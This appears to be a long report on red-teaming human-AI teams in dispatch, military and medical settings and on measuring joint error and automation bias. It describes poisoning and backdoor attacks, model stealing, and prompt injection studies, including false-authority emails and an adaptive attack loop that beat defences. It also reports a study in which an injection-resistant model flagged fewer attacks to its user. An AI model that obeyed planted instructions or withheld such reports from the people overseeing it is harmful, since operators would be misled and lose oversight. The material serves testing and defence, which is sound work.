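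Crude methods have the better record outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues recount that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that several US states used for benefit claims. Some people wore masks, and others held up pictures or videos of somebody else. US prosecutors later described a New Jersey man who got fake driving licences past ID.me by wearing wigs. Kunertova (2026) writes in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, that satellite-navigation jamming and communications blackouts already shape combat in the war in Ukraine. But range, power and antennas limit jamming, and it does little against a drone that communicates with nobody.

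There is less evidence that the sophisticated methods work in the field. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, studied attacks that hide objects from US military AI and found many of them infeasible in the field, because the attacker needs to know too much about the model and often has no practical way to deliver the alteration. The RAND team added that combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further. SABER, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, likewise starts from the premise that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

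Test teams can imitate all of this without transmitting anything. Real jamming would hit every receiver in range, including those of people outside the exercise, so staff delete or replace the signal in the simulator's feed. To imitate an altered object, they can photograph a printed prop in a closed yard, from the distances and angles of the real camera, and insert the pictures. The operator then gets a wrong label on something that may look ordinary, such as a stop sign with a few stickers. She can catch the error only if her screen shows the picture as well as the label.

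### Training data, altered inputs and stolen models

In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker gets altered examples into the training data to teach the model a wrong association. Vassilev and colleagues consider this difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, and the cases they document all involve systems that kept learning from data sent by strangers. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter. Somebody also submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-identification service, until the service misclassified that family. A dispatch aid would be open to similar attacks if it were retrained every month on the centre's call log, but not if it were frozen.

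A *backdoor* is a planted association that has no effect until a trigger appears. In one experiment on face recognition, the triggers were ordinary objects such as sunglasses and earrings. Resilience Media (2026), covering a study by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, says a backdoor can be planted in the training data, the model's architecture or its trained parameters. A dispatch centre that buys its aid from a supplier has little control over any of these, and an acceptance test without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, calls covert poisoning of an opponent's AI "operationally viable". *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the policy institute IAPS, includes poisoning among failures that researchers have seen in experiments with advanced models. Neither paper describes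 a confirmed case from a battlefield.

Test teams use adversarial examples later, when the model is in use. Researchers have made recordings that sound almost the same as the original but that a speech-to-text model transcribes as any sentence they choose, which is a risk for dispatchers who read transcripts. A black-box attacker, who can't see the model's internals, has to search for an alteration that works, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Stealing a model helps with the search. The attacker can't copy the model exactly but can train a stand-in that makes similar mistakes, test alterations on it in private, and then use them on the real system. The operator sees none of this, although someone reading the server logs might.

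The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes a real attack that reached the people behind a model. A commercial detector of phishing web pages sent the pages it was unsure about to security analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers found 100 adversarial examples made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. The tricks only had to make the detector unsure, which left the decision to an analyst and took up the analyst's time. The taxonomy does not report how often the analysts were right.

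Exercise staff can test a crew without a real poisoning attack by running a *Wizard-of-Oz* test, in which a hidden person plays the AI, or by scripting wrong outputs for a few chosen cases. A scripted error shows how the crew responds, but not whether a real attacker could have caused it. The red team should therefore produce the same error in a copy of the real model before the crew arrives.

### Prompt injection

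A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text or images in that material to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to one that has let attackers slip commands into databases for decades.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents that use a computer on somebody's behalf by putting malicious instructions on their screens. The researchers built replicas of a shop, a travel site, a news site, an email service and a messaging service, and wrote 306 test cases. For example, an agent asked to find cheap glasses might meet a pop-up telling it to open a bank file. On some sites, the attacks deceived agents confined to a browser in up to 100 per cent of cases and agents that control a whole computer in up to 51 per cent. Each agent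 ran in an isolated environment with invented files, which is a good model for safe testing. A person watching the screen would usually have noticed the attack, but the scenario assumes that the user has delegated the task and gone away, so the figures describe unattended agents. A crew that does watch might stop many of these attacks.

Watching helps less when the planted text contains no obvious command. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, each pair differing in one clause. One version claimed an authority that the user had not granted, for example by stating that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply. Two detectors built to catch prompt injection scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. The test is hard and perhaps unfair, because nobody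 could tell from the email alone whether the claim was true, but deployed detectors have to work under the same limitation.

They argue that whether an agent should act depends on facts such as who is asking and on what authority. An attacker can make a false claim about any of these facts that, if true, would make the action proper. An agent that cannot check the claim must either accept it, and sometimes obey an attacker, or refuse it, and sometimes block a genuine request. So no fixed rule stops every attack without stopping some legitimate work. They call the argument informal, and it depends heavily on the agent having no independent way to check. In many workplaces, an employee can check by phoning the department head, which makes that employee the next target.

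They tested an email assistant that ready-made attacks fooled less than 1 per cent of the time. A red-teaming loop that kept revising the false context succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time, so a red team that replays a stock list of attacks can greatly underestimate how vulnerable a system is. They also showed 4,300 emails with planted instructions to a model trained to resist injection and to the original model without that training, and told both to report anything suspicious. Neither sent the email that the attackers wanted, but the original flagged 89.8 per cent of the attacks to the user and the protected model only 54.6 per cent. A test of the agent's actions would score them equally, although the protected model leaves its operator much less informed. The finding comes from a single model family, so other kinds of protection may not reduce reporting.

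Prompt injection ranks first on the list of risks to language-model applications kept by OWASP, a software-security body, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call it the most critical weakness in deployed agents. The OWASP ranking does not show how many incidents occur, though, and an operator who receives a neat summary may never learn that there was an incident to report.

### What the operator is shown

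Some attacks succeed by changing how sure the operator feels. Many systems show a confidence score, and an attacker who can search for inputs the model misreads can also search for ones it misreads with high confidence. In the phishing case, a high-confidence error would have kept the page from the analysts, because they saw only the pages the model was uncertain about. Attackers can also manipulate the explanations a system gives. If a planted email leads an assistant to treat a payment as approved by head office, the assistant may cite that approval in its explanation to the operator.

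Staff can imitate this with little effort by writing the explanation and score by hand for a few cases. To separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the wrong answer, they need to show other crews the same wrong answer without the explanation. Experiments covered later measure how much misleading explanations influence people.

The clearest example outside the laboratory is an error with no sign of an attacker. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system drew on both signals intelligence and public data. The article uses the case to warn about mixing sources, since an adversary might be able to cause a similar error deliberately by planting material in the public data.

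### The operator as the target

An attacker may target the operator instead of the AI. The attacker can impersonate a colleague or superior to exploit their authority, using a cloned voice over the phone, or can flood the operator with alarms so that there is no time to check anything else. The FBI has warned about floods of calls to emergency centres, so this second method is already in use. Some of the ID.me fraudsters used deepfaked faces, and a person on a video call may be no harder to fool than a face-recognition service. Kunertova expects adversaries to use generative AI to impersonate NATO leaders and journalists.

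An attacker can get the same false report to both the AI aid and its operator. For example, an attacker might post an invented account of a chemical leak, which the aid picks up and summarises, and then phone the dispatch centre to report the same leak. The dispatcher may count the summary and the call as two sources. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study of military command, warns that AI-generated content is making it harder to tell reliable information from noise.

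Impersonation attacks are the easiest to stage and also the easiest to get wrong. The dispatch exercise banned impersonating a colleague, and a team that wants to allow it needs explicit permission in the rules of engagement. Role-players can play invented staff members, and the team should clone only the voices of people who have agreed to it. Nobody should ask an operator for a real password. Operators also need a way to verify callers during the run, since otherwise they can only guess.

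### Links between people and machines

An attacker can delay or block information without deceiving anyone. Suppose a defence system gives its operator ten seconds to stop it from firing. If the picture reaches her four seconds late and her veto takes four seconds to travel back, she has two seconds to think. An attacker can cause delay by interfering with the network or by giving the model inputs that make it compute for longer. Vassilev and colleagues call the second method an energy-latency attack.

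Communications fail often enough in war that planners now assume they will. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), another Atlantic Council report, advises the US military to presume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. RAND's study of command systems notes that much of the infrastructure armed forces depend on is also in civilian hands. Its owners may therefore have other priorities when it fails.

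Delaying or cutting a video feed is the simplest attack for a test team to imitate, because the simulator's software can do it. The team's main choice is what the screen shows during the attack. A frozen image of an empty road looks the same as a live one, and an operator watching six feeds may not notice that one has stopped. Planners can run the delay with and without a visible clock on each image to learn whether the crew overlooked a sign of the attack or the screen showed none.

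### How weak attacks combine

In a hypothetical harbour, one officer keeps watch at night. An AI camera system labels each approaching boat, and she checks the label against the radio beacon that local boats carry. She sends the patrol to any boat the camera marks as unknown and to most boats without a beacon. In a simulator, a red team tries to bring a boat without a beacon past her, 100 times under each condition. The team can disguise the boat so that the camera sometimes labels it a fishing boat, jam the beacon receiver, and have a role-player phone her as a technician to say the receiver is down for maintenance. All the figures are invented.

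| Attacks used | Wrong labels | Caught by the officer | Boats that get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise only | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Jamming only | 0 | None to catch | 0 |
| False call only | 0 | None to catch | 0 |
| Disguise and jamming | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| All three | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The disguise fails on its own because the missing beacon exposes the boat. Jamming hides every boat's beacon, so a missing beacon no longer identifies the intruder. But the blank receiver makes the officer uneasy, and she still sends the patrol to half of the mislabelled boats. The call gives her an innocent explanation for the blank receiver.

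A red team that tried each attack separately would have dropped the jamming and the call as useless. A test of the camera system alone would have counted 30 wrong labels whenever the boat was disguised, and would not have shown the difference between 2 boats and 25. The chain also removes the protection that Zhang and colleagues recommended, which was to combine sensors, because that helps only while more than one sensor works. Testing every combination of the three attacks takes eight conditions, which is a lot for a small group of crews. Running the whole chain first and, if it succeeds, repeating it with one attack removed each time takes at most four.

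### What is plausible against military AI

Kunertova used interviews and a closed workshop to study how an adversary would attack NATO's AI. The experts thought the most likely attacks were blinding the sensors on surveillance platforms, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, cutting undersea cables, and spying in suppliers' laboratories. None of these requires a finely tuned adversarial example, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found four years earlier.

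The same experts judged the human to be the most vulnerable component, ahead of data and algorithms, and computing power the least vulnerable. Yet none of the four actions they rated most likely is aimed directly at the operator. The two answers are compatible if attacks on sensors and data do their damage through people. Kunertova reports the concern that decision-makers short of time will rely more on AI outputs that may be compromised, without knowing where the odd results come from. The harbour officer faces this risk once her receiver goes blank.

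RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, published in September 2026 for the British Foreign Office, worked through five scenarios and found that attacks on AI may favour the attacker over the defender. Even a perceived weakness could make a country's defence less credible to allies and enemies. Cheap tools let non-state groups join in, which makes it harder to work out who is responsible. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, an attack meant for one could hit the other by accident. Kunertova's most plausible future is calmer, with risks that disciplined security and a resilient power supply can contain, though that report also warns of accidental escalation. Both studies rely on scenarios and expert judgement, so they can identify attacks that deserve attention but cannot estimate how often to expect them.

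They agree that a crew may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction. RAND thinks this could lead states to miscalculate, because a government that mistakes a fault for an attack may retaliate against someone who did nothing. To test the start of that process, the receiver should break in some harbour runs with no attacker involved, and observers should record what the officer reports to her superiors and how certain she sounds.

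## How is joint failure measured?

In the hypothetical harbour, 25 boats got in because the camera mislabelled 30 and the officer caught only five. If the red team reported only the 25, the harbour's managers would not know whether to improve the camera or relieve the officer. A useful measure separates the machine's mistakes from the operator's and shows how they combine.

### The joint error rate

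The *joint error rate* is the share of cases in which the final outcome, after AI and operator have both acted, is wrong. It depends on three rates:

- *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong.
- *c* is the chance that the operator overrides a wrong recommendation and corrects it.
- *h* is the chance that the operator overturns a right recommendation.

The AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and a share 1 − *c* of those errors survives, which contributes *p*(1 − *c*). It is right in the other 1 − *p*, and the operator spoils a share *h* of those, which contributes (1 − *p*)*h*. No case belongs to both groups, so the two shares add up:

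joint error rate = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses the same split to calculate accuracy, adding the right recommendations people follow to the wrong ones they override.

The formula can be checked against experimental results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was wrong in a quarter of cases. People who saw only the AI's overall verdict overrode 43.8 per cent of its wrong recommendations and 32.2 per cent of its right ones. The formula gives an error rate of 0.25 × 0.562 + 0.75 × 0.322, or 38.2 per cent, which matches the 61.8 per cent accuracy in the experiment. These people did worse than the AI alone because, in every 100 cases, they corrected about 11 wrong recommendations but overrode about 24 right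 ones. An operator improves on the AI only when *pc* is larger than (1 − *p*)*h*.

For the dispatch centre, the cases are the target calls, and the outcome is wrong if no ambulance leaves within five minutes. Suppose the aid normally ranks 5 per cent of these calls too low, and the red team's wording raises this to 40 per cent. Dispatchers correct 60 per cent of the errors in time at normal load but only 30 per cent in a surge. In all conditions, they pass over 2 per cent of the calls that the aid ranks correctly, so *h* is 0.02. All these figures are invented.

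| Condition | *p* | *c* | AI errors left uncorrected | Right rankings overturned | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, normal load | 0.05 | 0.6 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Attack, normal load | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16.0% | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| No attack, surge | 0.05 | 0.3 | 3.5% | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| Attack, surge | 0.4 | 0.3 | 28.0% | 1.2% | 29.2% |

In a surge without an attack, the dispatchers raise the error rate slightly, from 5 per cent for the aid alone to 5.4 per cent. During an attack in a surge, they cut it from 40 per cent to 29.2 per cent. A director who tested only the first condition might decide to let the aid work without them.

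The formula is exact when testers measure all three rates in the same runs, because it only sorts and counts the cases. It becomes a prediction when they apply a rate measured in one condition to another. The table includes such a prediction, since it uses the same *c* with and without an attack. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people soon relied too much on good automation and too little on poor automation, so *c* and *h* may change when *p* does. A crew that has watched the aid fail several times might check everything, which would raise both *c* and *h*. An attacker who chooses errors that look right would lower *c*.

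The formula makes three further assumptions. The first is that the AI makes a recommendation in every case, but many systems only raise alerts. Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose in *MDEF-AI* that clinicians take the lack of an alert as reassurance, though they have not yet tested this. Testers can allow for it by counting silence as a recommendation to do nothing. The other two assumptions are that each case has a clear right outcome and that all wrong outcomes are equally bad.

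The last assumption can hide harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The experts gave up a correct estimate for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it moved the resulting estimates further from the truth, so measuring only the error rate would have missed the effect.

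### Why separate tests miss 10.5 points

To save money, the dispatch centre might test the attack and the surge only separately, comparing each with the baseline of 3.9 per cent. The attack adds 13.3 percentage points and the surge adds 1.5, so adding these effects to the baseline predicts 18.7 per cent for both together. The table shows 29.2 per cent, which is 10.5 points higher.

The surge lowers *c* by 0.3, which lets more of the aid's errors through, and the attack makes those errors eight times as common. On an ordinary night, the surge lets through errors on an extra 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 per cent, of calls. During an attack, it lets through errors on an extra 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent. The difference is the missing 10.5 points, which equals the rise in *p* multiplied by the fall in *c* (0.35 × 0.3).

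Statisticians call this excess an *interaction*, and they call a test of every combination of factors a *crossed design*. Calculating the interaction takes all four results: 29.2 − 17.2 − 5.4 + 3.9 = 10.5. Planners who had measured *p* and *c* in the separate tests could have predicted 29.2 from the formula, but only by assuming that the attack does not change *c* and the surge does not change *p*. If overloaded dispatchers also stopped reading summaries that looked routine, *c* might fall to 0.1, and the joint error rate would be 37.2 per cent. Only a test with both the attack and the surge would reveal that. Planners who compared only the calmest and worst conditions would see the whole rise of 25.3 points, but would not know whether to spend money on the aid or on staffing.

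Crossed designs need a lot of data. Mishra and colleagues crossed two changes to the AI's display, and their estimate of the interaction was about half as precise as their estimate of either change alone. Precision grows with the square root of the sample, so they would have needed about four times as many people to measure the interaction equally well. In the dispatch exercise, the eight crews handle 32 target calls in each condition, so at the invented rates the testers should expect about 1, 6, 2 and 9 wrong outcomes in the four rows of the table. The interaction amounts to only three or four calls, which a little chance variation could hide.

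### Compared with what?

The centre wants to know whether its crews do better with the aid. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. These 171 results may not be typical, but they suggest that a study comparing people who use AI only with unaided people can find a gain even when the AI alone would have done better.

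Suppose the dispatch centre's postponed runs without the aid show that unaided crews get 12 per cent of target calls wrong in a surge. The aid would then help in an ordinary surge, when crews using it get 5.4 per cent wrong, but do harm in a surge with an attack, when they get 29.2 per cent wrong. It would be worth keeping on during surges unless more than about 28 per cent of them involved an attack.

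People and machines may fail on the same cases, so a crew's unaided error rate does not predict how many of the aid's errors it will catch. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) defines *excess joint error* as the rate at which both are wrong, minus the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose the aid misranks 5 per cent of calls and unaided dispatchers get 12 per cent wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.6 per cent of calls. If both are in fact wrong on 3 per cent, the excess is 2.4 percentage points.

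Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar overlap in more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When the AI was wrong and one person disagreed with it, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer also disagreed with it only 47 per cent of the time. Cases that mislead both the AI and an unaided person are the best for an attacker to look for.

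### Over-reliance and under-reliance

In the formula, the over-reliance rate is 1 − *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, and the under-reliance rate is *h*. Testers need both, since an operator who rejected every recommendation would have an over-reliance rate of zero.

Many researchers measure how often people agree with the AI, which is less informative. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, eight of which recorded this rate. Schoeffer and colleagues show the problem with an example in which an AI gets seven of ten cases right and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations. All ten decisions are right if the person rejects the three wrong recommendations, but only four are right if the person rejects three correct ones.

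Accuracy can mislead too. When Mishra and colleagues showed people the AI's separate verdicts on a car's photographs and specifications, with explanations, accuracy rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. But people also became more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right, overturning fewer right recommendations (22.6 per cent instead of 32.2) and catching fewer wrong ones (35.4 per cent instead of 43.8). If these rates stay fixed, the formula implies that the richer display lowers accuracy once the AI is wrong in more than about 53 per cent of cases. An attacker picks cases in which the AI is almost always wrong, so the display that improved average accuracy would make the attack more effective.

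Neither *c* nor *h* measures what operators would have decided without the AI. Many researchers therefore ask people to answer, show them the AI's advice, and let them change their answer. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which people keep their answer when they started out right and the AI is wrong. Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted right advice 34 per cent of the time and resisted wrong advice 80 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent mostly reflects a reluctance to switch at all. People switched to right advice only 14 points more often than to wrong advice, and that gap would have been zero if they couldn't tell the two apart. In the model that Woods used, they had low sensitivity and a strict response criterion.

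For estimates on a scale, researchers can use *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by how far their first estimate was from it. A pathologist who first estimates 40 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 scores 0.5, whether or not 60 was right.

In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues object that in many real jobs nobody decides before the AI does, and that people may cling to their first guess. Having dispatchers rank the queue before seeing the aid's ranking would change their job. The dispatch exercise therefore measures *c* and *h* directly and uses the runs without an attack to show how crews handle the same emergencies when the aid has not been misled.

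### Time, workload and confidence

Testers also record the *time to detect* an attack, because a correction that comes after six minutes is too late at the dispatch centre. This requires a fixed start and an observable finish. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots through three flights with false navigation data. The false data began at a set distance from a point on the route, so every pilot had the same start. The finish was harder to define. In one flight the indicated speed fell to zero, and a pilot might notice a problem but mistake it for engine failure and start the procedure for that. Testers should time detection and correct diagnosis separately.

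Some crews never detect the attack, so they have no detection time to report. A crew that finds only one of four misranked calls, in one minute, has a better average time than a crew that finds all four in an average of five minutes. Reporting the share of calls found within the five-minute limit avoids this problem.

*Time to recover* runs from detection until the work is back to an acceptable standard, for example until no life-threatening call has been waiting more than five minutes. A system that makes routine work easier may make recovery harder. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but operators understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers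 who study drone crews also score communication and resilience, which a later section covers.

An average can hide the weakest crew, which is the one an attacker would most like to find. If seven crews send an ambulance in two minutes and one takes twelve, the average is three and a quarter minutes, well within the limit. Testers should therefore report the worst result as well as the average. They should also report the number of crews, because the worst of 20 crews will usually be worse than the worst of eight.

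After the simulation, the student pilots rated their workload with a version of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. Durieux and colleagues averaged the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100. In the dispatch exercise, a similar score would help check whether a surge puts crews under stress. If they reported little more work than at normal load, a good result in the surge would prove little about how they perform under stress. The score measures how hard the work felt, so a crew could miss every planted call and still report a low workload.

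Testers should also check confidence against behaviour, because Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), researchers asked participants how many answers they had got right and subtracted the actual number. A dispatcher who thinks she handled 22 of 24 calls correctly, but handled 18 correctly, scores +4. Testers should also average the size of the gaps, ignoring their signs, because one person's +4 and another's −4 would otherwise average to zero and look like perfect self-knowledge.

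### What a few crews can prove

If 20 crews go through an attack and none fails, the test rules out only failure rates above about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance that all 20 crews succeed is (1 − *f*)^20, which is 5 per cent when *f* is 13.9 per cent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the general upper limit for *n* independent trials without a failure as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at this confidence level. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation 3/*n*.

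The upper limit on the failure rate is 31 per cent for the dispatch centre's eight crews and 53 per cent for the four crews in its retest. To show a failure rate below 5 per cent, the centre would need to test 59 crews without a failure, and it employs only twelve.

Giving each crew more calls does not make up for testing too few crews. Suppose half of all crews scan the whole queue by habit and catch every planted call, while the other half work from the top and miss every one. The true miss rate is 50 per cent, but testing a single crew on 100 planted calls would produce either no misses or 100. A crew's results are also linked across calls because the same tired people handle them all, and because a crew that spots one misranked call will start looking for others.

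*Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* (Parsons, Teare and Sitch, 2018) shows how to correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of observations in each group. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if observations within a group are no more alike than those from different groups, and 1 if observations within a group are identical. Suppose it is 0.5 for dispatch crews. With eight crews in each condition and four target calls per crew, the divisor is 2.5, so the 32 calls are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. With 20 target calls per crew, the divisor is 10.5, and the 160 calls are equivalent to about 15. With 16 crews and four calls each, the 64 calls would be equivalent to about 26.

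## Do professionals catch deliberately wrong AI advice?

Researchers have measured *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that operators correct, mostly in desk experiments with doctors and nurses. The experiments below did not tailor the errors to the participants, so they measure the effect of a faulty AI rather than a skilled adversary. The results vary widely. Inexperienced radiologists misjudged four in five mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, while military cadets switched to a wrong answer about one time in twelve.

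### Radiologists and false suggestions

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) attributes the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine to an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

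A smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used brain scans on which an AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Nine readers judged the scans with and without the AI's marks. The table gives both experiments' results by reader experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Same scans rated normal, false AI finding |
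|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, and the most experienced readers of brain scans were not misled. But each group's percentages come from only 30 readings, which is too few to show that experts can't be misled. With mammograms, even the most experienced radiologists were right in fewer than half of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

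The two experiments also measure different things. The brain-scan readers had a baseline without AI, so the drop in their scores is the harm done by the false findings. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so their gap also includes the benefit of right suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated 60 per cent of the mammograms correctly (an invented figure), about 40 points of the 60-point gap would be harm from wrong suggestions and 20 would be the benefit of right ones.

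An AI can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. The group was small and the researchers included many AI errors in the test, so Sánchez treats the result as preliminary.

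### Nurses and joint activity testing

Woods argued in 1985 that designers should judge a machine and its user as a pair, and he later helped turn that idea into a test method called *joint activity testing*. He and two colleagues at Ohio State University, Dane Morey and Mike Rayo, have used it since 2020. Testers choose a range of difficult cases, so that the AI performs well on some, passably on others and badly on the rest. People work through the cases with and without the AI, and the testers report the results separately for each level of AI performance. At the dispatch centre, there would be separate scores for calls the aid ranks first, calls it ranks somewhat too low and calls it puts near the bottom.

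The largest of these tests involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Morey, Rayo and Woods in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed vital signs and laboratory results from ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. In some conditions, they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. Good performance meant high concern for the patients who did have an emergency and low concern for the others.

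Compared with working without AI, participants were 53 to 67 per cent better at telling patients in danger from stable ones when the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when the predictions were most misleading. A drop of 100 per cent means they couldn't tell the two groups apart at all, and a larger drop means they worried more about the stable patients than about the ones in danger.

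An average over all cases would hide this. Suppose an AI makes nurses 60 per cent better on nine cases in ten and 110 per cent worse on the tenth. The average is a gain of 43 per cent, so a hospital that looked only at the average would buy the tool. The average would stay positive until the AI was badly wrong on about 35 per cent of cases.

The misleading predictions seem to have been the AI's own mistakes on real cases, not invented ones. The AI struggled with some patients whom nurses assessed easily without it. Because they failed on different cases, the nurses and the AI appeared to complement each other. But when the nurses saw a misleading prediction for one of those easy patients, they often got the patient wrong too. A low rate of shared errors when each works alone therefore does not show that people will catch the AI's mistakes once they can see its answer.

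The researchers also tested whether explanations help. Some participants saw the patient's data with annotations marking the values that mattered, either alone or alongside the prediction. Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone pushed people in the same directions as predictions did, but less strongly. In some cases the marked data did not support the AI's prediction, so a careful reader could have spotted the conflict. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

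After further analysis, Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that the participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and that they were not lazy or knowingly leaving the decision to the AI. Most participants were undergraduates, so the numbers may not hold for an experienced ward team, although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience. The test was unusually large for the laboratory, whose earlier tests mostly had 20 to 30 participants.

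### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

Dratsch and colleagues showed every radiologist a suggestion for every image, but Qazi and colleagues let doctors decide whether to look at the AI's advice. They ran their trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference material and optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six.

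About 70 per cent of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to the journal summary service NEJM Clinician. Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those whose recommendations contained errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1 per cent with erroneous ones.

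The 14-point loss probably understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation. According to the trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors also earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, citing evidence for and against them, and proposing sensible next steps, so a doctor with the wrong diagnosis could still score. Three of the six recommendations contained no planted error. If the 14 points are an average over all six cases and the whole loss came from the other three, the loss on those three averaged about 28 points.

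The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not remove the problem, but not that the training was useless. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have lost more. The same team has since tested on-screen nudges in Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

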